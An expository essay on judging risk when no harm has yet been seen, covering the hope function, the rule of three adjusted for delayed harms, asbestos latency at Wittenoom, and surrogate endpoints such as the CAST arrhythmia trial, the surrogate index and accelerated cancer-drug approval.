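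When every boiler has the same type of seal, observing many boilers can make up for a short wait. Suppose that 1% of faulty seals leak within a year, independently of each other. If the seals are faulty, the chance that 300 boilers all get through the year without a leak is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A year without leaks therefore lowers the engineer's probability that the seals are faulty from 10% to about 0.5%. But if no faulty seal leaks before its eighth year, the engineer learns nothing about whether the seals are faulty from a first year without leaks, even with a million boilers.

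### The letter in the desk

As time passes without a harm, the harm can become less likely ever to happen and yet more likely to happen soon. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put the letter in a desk with eight drawers, and if he did, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one and keeps finding them empty.

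If the letter is in the desk, searching i drawers finds it with probability i/8. When those i drawers are all empty, putting p = 0.8 and F = i/8 into the formula gives a chance of (8 − i)/(10 − i) that the letter is in the desk. It is equally likely to be in any of the 8 − i unopened drawers, so the chance that it is in the next one is 1/(10 − i).

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
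|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both columns are correct. We can treat the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two more drawers outside the desk, so the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten places. Opening an empty drawer rules out one place, which makes each remaining place more likely. But every place ruled out is in the desk, while the two outside remain, so the probability that the letter is in the desk falls.

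Waiting for a bus works the same way. Two tourists arrive at a stop at 11:30 p.m. and know that 60% of the city's routes still run this late, with a bus every half hour. If theirs does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. As they wait and no bus comes, the chance that it will come at all falls from 3/5 to 5/9 at 11:35, 3/7 at 11:45 and 1/5 at 11:55. At the same times, the chance that it will come within the next five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5.

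The near-term chance of a harm can rise in the same way as the near-term chance of a bus. Falk and colleagues take an example from Graham Greene, whose character Dr Fischer offers six guests a barrel of six Christmas crackers. Five contain large cheques, and he tells the guests that the sixth contains a bomb, though this may be a hoax. If the chance of a real bomb is one half, the first guest runs a risk of 1/12. After five safe pulls, the chance that there was ever a bomb has dropped from one half to 1/7, but the last guest's risk has risen from 1/12 to 1/7, because any bomb must be in the last cracker. One guest, Mrs Montgomery, pushes ahead of another because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. This gains her nothing, because before anyone has pulled a cracker, every place in the queue carries the same risk of 1/12. A later guest faces a riskier cracker only if the earlier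 ones turn out to be harmless.

The near-term chance rises under some delay distributions and falls under others. If an absent-minded searcher forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time, both chances fall. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try has dropped from 10% to 7.6%. Harms that occur at random, with no tendency to come later rather than sooner, follow this pattern. A part that wears out should behave more like the ordinary search, because years without trouble use up the safe part of its life.

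### How people judge an empty search

Falk and colleagues gave these problems to 61 students, 36 of them undergraduates and the rest school students aged 17 or 18. Each student answered one question about the whole search or wait and one about the next step. Some versions asked for probabilities, while others asked only whether the chance had risen, fallen or stayed the same. No student gave a correct set of three numbers. Thirty-five students said the overall chance fell and 27 said the chance for the next step rose, but only 12 got both directions right.

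Students held one number fixed in about two thirds of the answers. Some left the overall chance at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others left each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten percentage points for every empty one, which gave 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers, instead of 78%, 67% and 33%. When the event is a harm, people who make the first mistake are not reassured by even a long clean record, while those who make the second are reassured too much. After seven empty drawers, they put the remaining chance at less than a third of its true value.

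The probability describes what the searcher knows, but the researchers suspect that students treated it as a property of the desk. All the students had taken some introductory statistics, which may have made this worse, because it teaches that a run of heads does not make tails more likely. Several applied this lesson to the drawers, and one compared the search to a lottery. But tosses of a fair coin are independent, whereas finding a drawer empty is evidence about where the letter is.

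Students did much better on a different version of the problem, in which the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was certainly in one of the ten. The numbers were the same as before, but students could see where the search would not reach. Of 54 students, 18 gave three correct numbers. In a second group of 109, 44% did so for the whole search and 67% for the next drawer. None of the original 61 students had given three correct numbers, but the comparison is imperfect because the groups were made up of different students.

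All 163 students in the two groups then received the original bus problem, and none solved it. The researchers think the locked drawers gave students a picture that the bus problem lacks, because a route that has stopped running does not correspond to any interval of time. One can supply the picture by imagining that the bus will certainly come between 11:30 and 12:20, but that the tourists will leave at midnight. The same method works for products, if one treats a sound boiler as one whose seal will leak after everyone has stopped watching. The experiments did not test whether students would do better with this version of the bus problem.

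Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, found similar mistakes with simpler numbers. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. A passenger arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Only those two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so he has a 50% chance of catching the bus. Most people answered 10% or 90%.

Search-and-rescue planners reason this way. They divide the search area into segments, give each a probability of containing the missing person, and set aside some probability for "the rest of the world". When a team searches a segment without finding the person, the planners lower its probability with the formula for the faulty seal, replacing F(t) with the chance that the team would have found the person if they were there. The probabilities of the other segments and of the rest of the world rise. Hill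 (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, reports that when a search takes too long, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners extended it too late.

Hill showed 32 experienced searchers a map and asked them how likely it was that a missing deer hunter was still inside the marked area. Half then judged five segments inside it, one at a time, while the other half judged five routes by which he could have left. Afterwards, the first group's average probability that he was outside fell from 16% to 14%, and the second group's rose from 19% to 22%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 showed the effect. Planners with more experience were, if anything, more prone to it. Because the hunter was fictional, the study can't show which group was closer to the truth.

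A difference of a few percentage points in the starting estimate can still matter later. Suppose teams search the whole area with an 80% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and they don't find him. A planner who began with a 14% probability that he was outside the area should now be at 45%, while one who began with 22% should be at 59%, so only the second should think it more likely than not that he had left.

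### The rule of three

All these calculations need a starting probability, but doctors often use a rule that doesn't need one. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) called it the rule of three. If none of n patients has suffered some harm, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance that no patient is harmed. If each of n patients independently runs a risk r, that chance is (1 − r)^n. For small r this is close to e^(−rn), which is about 0.05 when rn = 3. A risk of 3/n would therefore leave all n patients unharmed about one time in twenty, and any higher risk would do so less often. With 100 patients the limit is 3%. The approximation is good even for 20 patients, where it gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%.

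Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit for the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One of the papers had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature, or even irresponsible, when they rest on a single study.

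A surgeon knows about a severed artery at once, so every operation in these series counts in full. When the harm takes time to appear, a recent case counts for less. Suppose that case i has gone on long enough for a share F_i of the eventual harms to have shown. The chance that it has produced a visible harm is then rF_i instead of r, and the chance that no case has done so is

(1 − rF_1) × (1 − rF_2) × … × (1 − rF_n) ≈ e^(−r ΣF_i)

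Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/ΣF_i. The sum is the number of fully observed cases that would provide the same evidence.

If 300 users of a new drug have each been watched until F = 0.2, they provide as much evidence as 60 users watched to the end. The upper limit for the risk is therefore 5%, rather than the 1% that the ordinary rule would give. The limit would also be 5% if 100 of the users had reached F = 0.5 and the other 200 only F = 0.05. If nobody in the hospital with 300 patients had died by the end of month three, the limit would have been 3%, because only the 100 month-one patients would have counted.

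The evidence is weaker still if some harms go unreported. If only half of the drug's users would report a harm, the 300 users count as 30 and the limit doubles to 10%. A company that sells a product quickly and hears no complaints may therefore have very little evidence that the product is safe, even if it has many customers.

### Asbestos at Wittenoom

The delayed rule is only as good as the F used in it, and the history of asbestos shows how wrong F can be. From 1943 until 1966, a single company mined blue asbestos at Wittenoom in Western Australia. The dust causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Berry, Reid and colleagues (2012), in *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, followed 6,489 men and 419 women who had worked for the company, three quarters of them for less than a year. Doctors reported the first mesothelioma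 in November 1960 and the second in October 1969, three years after the mine had closed. By the end of 2008, 329 workers had developed the disease, or 4.8% of the workforce.

The time between starting work and diagnosis can provide a test of the rule. In the table below, F is the share of the 329 cases that had appeared by each point, applied to an imaginary group of 1,000 workers with no cases. The ordinary rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% in every row.

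| Years since starting work | Share of the 329 cases diagnosed | Upper limit with no case in 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6% | 49% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| 25 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 27% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 68% | 0.4% |

At Wittenoom's rate, about two of 1,000 workers would have fallen ill in their first 20 years, so a group that size would have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of having no cases by then. In that event, the ordinary rule would have given an upper limit of one-sixteenth of the true risk. The delayed rule would have given a limit of 6.6%, which is above the true risk. The limit of 49% after 15 years means that the workers' health so far is almost no evidence of either safety or danger. What to do in that situation depends on how bad and how permanent the harm would be.

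Nobody had this table in 1960. The company's workforce dates from 1943, so the first patient had worked there for less than 18 years before the diagnosis. An analyst who took that lag as typical would have assumed that at least half of all cases appear within 20 years. The lag was too short to be typical because, as in a growing epidemic, the earliest cases were the ones that developed fastest. For 1,000 workers with no case after 20 years, the delayed rule would have given a limit of 0.6% or less, which is still about eight times too low.

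If F is unknown, a clean record limits only the product of r and F. For 1,000 workers, this product is probably below 0.3%, but that could be because the risk is low or because the lag is long. Observing more workers for the same length of time would lower the limit without separating the two explanations. Evidence about F has to come from elsewhere, such as older groups with the same exposure or knowledge of how the harm develops.

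For asbestos, such evidence came from a study of 17,800 North American insulation workers. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that the death rate from mesothelioma rises with the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure. With a power of 3.5, a worker's annual risk is about 11 times as high after 40 years as after 20. Cumulative risk then grows with the 4.5th power of time, so, ignoring other causes of death, only 1.6% of the mesothelioma deaths in the first 50 years occur in the first 20. In the first 15 years, the true rate may be even lower than this formula predicts.

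A risk that keeps rising has no natural end, so F reaches 1 only because the workers die of other causes. F and the lifetime risk therefore depend on who was exposed. Peto and colleagues calculated that men who started insulation work at 20 had about a 15% risk of dying of mesothelioma before age 80, compared with less than 1% for men who started at 50. A safety study that followed older recruits until they had all died could still have missed most of the danger to younger men.

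Even after many deaths, it was uncertain how many more would follow. Berry had predicted the future toll at Wittenoom from the 84 deaths among men up to the end of 1986. Five versions of the model, which differed mainly in how fast the lungs clear the fibres, gave totals by 2020 that ranged from 339 to 738. The version with no clearance predicted 509 deaths by 2008, and the version with the fastest clearance predicted 297. The actual number was 302, close to the lowest forecast. But over the last eight years that version had predicted 63 deaths and there were 74, so deaths were not declining as fast as even the best model implied. Berry and colleagues expected another 60 to 70 deaths among the men by 2020.

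Other groups of people have had different lags. *Inorganic Fiber Lung Burden in Subjects with Occupational and/or Anthropogenic Environmental Asbestos* reports on post-mortem cases from Broni, an Italian town with an asbestos plant. The median time from first exposure to diagnosis was 41 years for people exposed at work and 53 years for people exposed through their surroundings, and the longest was 80 years. In South Korea, the lag averaged 34 years for mesothelioma and 40 years for lung cancer from asbestos, according to *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics among Malignant Mesothelioma*. These figures leave out cases still to come, but they show that an F from one group or disease may not suit another, even when the cause is the same.

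Incomplete records also hid some of the harm at Wittenoom. More than 1,000 of the workers were Italian, and an unknown number had returned to Italy. When the researchers searched there, they found 304 of them, of whom 181 had died. Australian records cannot confirm that a person is still alive, so a worker who is missing from the death and cancer registers may be healthy or may be untraced.

### What one knew beforehand

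Critics also find the rule of three too pessimistic. Bayesian statisticians object that it ignores useful evidence known before the first case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk.

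A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution for the new dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, with an average risk of 0.15%, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022%, and the doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. This method gives the probability that the risk is high, which is what most people want to know, whereas a confidence limit only shows which risks would make a clean record surprising.

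Statisticians who want to avoid such judgements sometimes start from a distribution meant to express ignorance. A common choice treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and it gives a limit close to the 1.8% from the rule of three. But it also implies an even chance that the dye harms more than half of all patients, which no doctor believes. Other distributions that express ignorance equally well give very different limits when no harm has been observed, so there is no neutral starting point. With ten patients, the 95% limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

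A cautiously high estimate of the false-alarm rate can also make an illness look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at up to 0.023%. Because the disorder affects only one baby in 250,000, using that figure puts the chance that the girl was ill below 2%. Using the average rate from a distribution that drew on expert advice puts it at 5.3%.

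In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson make the related complaint that the rule gives a worst case when a manager often needs a best estimate. They propose 2/(5n) as that estimate. In one of their examples, a national audit put the risk of a preventable death from sepsis at 1%, and a hospital with new procedures then had no such deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 6%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they take to suggest an improvement. That inference is weak, because if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 60% chance of seeing no deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives an estimate below 1% after any 41 patients without a death, whether or not the new procedures have any effect.

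The Bayesian objection is sound, but it makes the conclusion depend on the starting distribution, especially when harm is delayed. If the 167 patients had been watched only until F = 0.2, they would count as about 33 fully observed patients, and the doctor's average would fall from 0.15% to about 0.07% instead of 0.022%. Most of the reassurance would then come from the assumption that the new dye resembles the old one. That assumption is reasonable for a similar chemical but much less so for one that works in a new way.

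The doctor should also account for uncertainty about F itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has a flaw, and that half of the possible flaws show within a year and the other half only after 20 years. A year without problems rules out the fast flaws and lowers the probability of a flaw to 5.3%, where it stays for the next 19 years.

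## Can an early signal stand in for the outcome?

An engineer who can't wait eight years for a boiler to leak can cut open a one-year-old seal and measure how far the rubber has hardened. The hardness is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that matters more. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, and schools use test scores as a surrogate for success in adult life. A surrogate can shorten a trial by years, but it can also mislead. The outcome may move in the opposite direction even when the surrogate data are complete and accurate, and correcting for lag won't fix that.

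### Why prediction is not enough

A surrogate can stand in for the outcome only if the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. People usually choose a surrogate because it predicts the outcome, which is a much weaker requirement. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), call it a common misconception that this is enough.

Suppose half of all heart patients have an abnormal heart tracing. Within a year, 16% of the patients with an abnormal tracing die, as do 4% of the others, so 10% die overall. A new drug reduces the share of patients with an abnormal tracing from a half to a third. If the drug did nothing else, 8% would die. But it also damages the liver, which adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of death, so 12% die.

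| Groups of 600 patients | Deaths with an abnormal tracing | Deaths with a normal tracing | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48 of 300 (16%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 60 (10%) |
| Treated, if the drug changed only the tracing | 32 of 200 (16%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 48 (8%) |
| Treated, with the liver damage | 40 of 200 (20%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 72 (12%) |

The tracing predicts death in every row. Even among patients who take the harmful drug, those with an abnormal tracing die two and a half times as often as those with a normal one. But investigators who measured only tracings would judge the drug a success, and enrolling more patients would make them more confident in that conclusion.

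Fleming and DeMets regard unintended effects like the liver damage as the most important reason why surrogates fail, but they describe others. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease, so removing it does not change the outcome. Or the disease may kill in several ways, and the drug may block only the one that the surrogate reflects. A surrogate can also make a good treatment look useless. If a vaccine prevented severe illness but not infection, a trial that counted only infections would miss the benefit.

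Even when a treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate, the change in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to alter the outcome. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets gave the example of new HIV drugs that greatly reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood, but only for a short time.

### Prentice's condition

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. For Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He then gave a working condition for meeting this definition. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The condition is

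P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, or the condition would be of no use. (Prentice wrote the condition for the death rate at each moment, with S standing for the surrogate's whole history up to then.)

The condition works because it leaves the treatment only one way to change the outcome. The chance of the outcome under treatment W is an average over the possible values s of the surrogate:

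P(Y | W) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | W)

W appears only in the last factor, so a treatment that doesn't shift the surrogate cannot shift the outcome. The middle row of the table satisfies the condition because patients with an abnormal tracing die at the same 16% rate with or without the drug. The bottom row violates it because their death rate rises to 20% with the drug.

Whether the condition holds depends on the treatment as well as the disease. Prentice points out that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but hardly in one of cholesterol drugs. How much people smoke might be a suitable measure for judging an anti-smoking campaign, but not a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

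His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the condition is to meet. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For the condition to hold, "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It must also be narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, those who were screened die at the same rate as those who were not. Broadening the category to satisfy the first requirement makes the second harder to satisfy.

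Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify and that they are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no events. To check the criteria, researchers also need the late outcomes that the surrogate was meant to replace. They can run the check on older treatments, but extending the result to a new treatment requires an assumption about how the new one works.

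### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors had good reasons to treat irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for sudden death. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives the standard account, in which these beats can degenerate into fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Patients with such arrhythmias also had almost four times the usual risk of dying of heart complications, according to Fleming and DeMets. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats effectively.

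The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, though nobody had tested whether they saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) set out to test this in people who had survived a heart attack and had extra beats with few or no symptoms. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, gives the entry requirement as at least six extra beats an hour. A copy of the trial's registry entry at Veeva, a software company, describes the design. Twenty-seven centres began enrolling in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to find out whether one suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main phase, where they were randomly assigned to the drug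 or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

By the end of March 1989, the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and 1,727 had responded and entered the main phase. Of these, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and 272 were in the comparison of moricizine with placebo. Because of the trial run, the drug had already worked on the surrogate in every patient who received one in the main phase.

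On 11 April 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial, reports that the board was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. The totals in NEJM Journal Watch come from the final analysis, which included some further patients and deaths.

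| | Encainide or flecainide: sudden deaths | Encainide or flecainide: all deaths | Placebo: sudden deaths | Placebo: all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1989 review | 33 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 9 | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final analysis | 43 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 16 | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on placebo, and the excess was largest for sudden death, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The trial had recorded only 15% of the deaths and other events it had planned for, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators continued comparing moricizine with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped, also because of excess deaths.

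Fleming and DeMets write that the reasons for such failures remain speculative even in retrospect. We therefore can't tell from the trial which part of the physiological account was wrong. But random assignment makes differences between the patients a very unlikely explanation for the deaths, and the trial run rules out the explanation that the drugs had failed to suppress the extra beats.

A smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can distract from deaths already in the data. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of 47 on placebo. Among patients available for measurement at week six, two of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, versus 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against arrhythmia, and added that the study was not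 designed to evaluate survival. Their comparison also excluded patients who had died, so if lorcainide killed those with the worst heart rhythms, the survivors' rhythms would have looked better even if the drug had improved nobody's.

Cholesterol has a mixed record as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 50 trials in which drugs, hormones and diets lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A 1% rise is weak evidence of harm, but anyone who looked only at cholesterol would have expected a fall. A later Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin, a newer drug, reduced cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

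Treatment guidelines may have applied the warning from CAST too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they extended it to patients with other kinds of heart disease, and to a similar drug, without relevant data. About eight in ten of the trial's patients enrolled soon after a heart attack, at a time when doctors restored blood flow to the heart less often than they do now. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that doctors switched to other drugs that also had toxic effects. These are fair objections to treating CAST as proof of harm in everyone. But neither these objections nor a longer record of suppressed abnormal heartbeats can show that flecainide is safe in the patients CAST left out.

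### Effects that reverse over time

An early count of the outcome can also be a surrogate for the final count. Doctors might compare deaths in the first month or the first two years, expecting the treatment with fewer early deaths to have fewer overall. Prentice's condition then requires that death rates after the early period not depend on the treatment. Surgery often violates this condition because an operation carries an immediate risk and brings its benefit later.

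Suppose 1,000 patients have an operation and 1,000 similar patients do not. In the first month, 5% of the surgical patients die, compared with 1% of the others. Over the next five years, 10% of the survivors who had surgery die, compared with 20% of the survivors who did not.

| | Deaths in the first month | Deaths in the next five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 50 of 1,000 | 95 of 950 | 145 |
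| No surgery | 10 of 1,000 | 198 of 990 | 208 |

After one month, surgery appears to kill five times as many people as it should, but by the end it has prevented 63 deaths. If the later deaths come at an even pace, the two treatments' death totals are equal after about two years, and a study that ends before then will make the wrong treatment look better.

Using the same delay distribution for both groups to correct for pending cases makes the comparison worse. After a month, 34% of the eventual deaths in the surgical group have occurred, but only 5% of those in the group without surgery. An analyst who used the delay distribution from patients without surgery to scale up the 50 surgical deaths would forecast 1,040 deaths among 1,000 patients. Each group needs its own delay distribution, and nobody has one yet for patients who receive a new operation.

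An early benefit can also fade or turn into harm. Analysts cannot tell from an early count whether a benefit will last, so they need some evidence about how early results have related to later ones.

### The surrogate index

Economists have tried to get this evidence from older records. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs an older dataset that contains both the early measurements and the late outcomes, though it need not record who received any treatment. It also needs data from a new experiment, which records the treatment and the early measurements but does not yet have late outcomes.

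The analyst first uses the older data to estimate the average late outcome for people with given early measurements S and given background characteristics X:

index = E(Y | S, X)

The analyst then calculates this index for everyone in the new experiment. The treated group's average minus the untreated group's average is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes help children finish high school. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with an increase of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with an increase of 1 percentage point. In a new experiment, small classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. The estimated effect on graduation is therefore 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 8 percentage points. The school has this estimate years before the children are old enough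 to graduate. The weights on the two scores come from the older records, so the school doesn't have to decide which test matters more.

This result is correct under three assumptions:

- Within the experiment, treatment is random, or at least unrelated to anything that affects the results once the analyst has allowed for background characteristics. It would fail if ambitious parents got their children into the small classes.
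- Prentice's condition holds for the early measurements taken together. It would fail if small classes also taught children to persevere, and this helped them to graduate without raising their scores.
- The early measurements have the same relation to the late outcome in the older data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this comparability and note that earlier work on surrogates had rarely stated it. It would fail if colleges had since made the same scores count for less, and pupils gave up sooner as a result.

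Using several measurements makes Prentice's condition more plausible, because they can cover more of the ways a treatment affects the outcome. They can also make up for one another's errors, as a written and an oral exam do when each measures the same skill imperfectly. But researchers cannot test the three assumptions with the method's data, which never include both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person.

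### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an experiment whose long-term outcomes were already known. Greater Avenues to Independence, or GAIN, was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, the programme group had 4,405 people and the comparison group had 1,040. Researchers had data on both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

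The economists hid Riverside's later results and tried to estimate this figure from the early results. For their older data, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without looking at who had been in the programme there. They also calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
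|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect on employment, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly, and then the advantage shrank. The index accounted for this because, at the other sites, having a job early on only partly predicted having one years later. The true effect on earnings was $249 a quarter, compared with estimates of $239 from the index and $327 from the naive method, both using six quarters of data.

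Once the economists had the late outcomes, they could also test the assumptions. To test Prentice's condition, they checked whether the programme still predicted employment among people with the same early record. When the record covered one quarter, it did, with a leftover effect of 5.2 points. With six quarters, the leftover effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Comparability failed the test. People in Riverside had an average employment rate 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and the same first six quarters, a gap three standard errors from zero. The index still came close, perhaps because subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally. The gap may not affect both groups equally next time. Without the comparability assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with any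 effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points. If we keep comparability and drop Prentice's condition instead, the range is −18.6 to +12.4 points.

The test was also easier than many real uses would be. The outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, so the first six quarters, used as the early signal, made up a sixth of it. Predicting adult earnings from a child's test scores would be harder, because the scores are not part of the earnings. The naive estimate also benefited from this overlap between signal and outcome, though, and was still far off.

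Other evidence is encouraging but limited. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the GAIN data and found that a version of the index came closer to the true effect when it included more quarters of data, and when it used earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. In a business setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index based on more than the first month of data matched the effect on 18-month revenue. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The library would help most with new programmes that resemble those already studied.

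### Cancer drugs approved early

Regulators rely on surrogates when patients may die before a full trial ends. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval pathway has let companies sell drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, common surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and the time until the disease gets worse. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

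*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examined cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed a significant improvement in survival. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed a significant improvement in it. The drugs in the other trials may still have helped patients, since a trial can be too small or too short to detect a real gain, and some may not have been designed to look for one. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that in more than half of accelerated approvals, companies also used a surrogate in the confirmatory trial.

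Drugs tested directly for their effect on survival can also have only a small benefit. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covered approvals from 2006 to January 2025. Among trials with survival as a main outcome, the median gain was 2.1 months.

The case for early approval is that patients can also die while waiting. Naci and colleagues estimated the effect of making patients wait for confirmatory trials, using 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, received the drugs during the period of early approval. Together they gained an estimated 76,164 years of life compared with waiting.

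The same figures support the case against. Only 45.3% of the patients received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Patients on drugs that didn't prolong life still faced the side effects. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Averages ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Unproven drugs can also stay on sale for years. In the count of 102 trials, drugs without a survival benefit took a median of 3.7 years to move from accelerated to full approval, compared with 2.2 years for drugs with one.

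Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68.4% of the years of life gained. If their early results stood out from the rest when the FDA approved them, the agency could have kept most of the benefit while approving far fewer drugs. Otherwise, a stricter rule would probably have delayed these three as well.

The evidence justifies provisional access to some drugs more than it justifies confidence in them. Naci and colleagues want companies to finish survival trials on time, and they want the FDA to act on the results and tell patients how uncertain the benefit is. Fleming and DeMets would use surrogates mainly in earlier trials, to decide which drugs to test in a large trial that measures survival or symptoms.

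### Goodhart's law

A surrogate that has passed every test can stop predicting the outcome once people have a reason to improve its value. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control.

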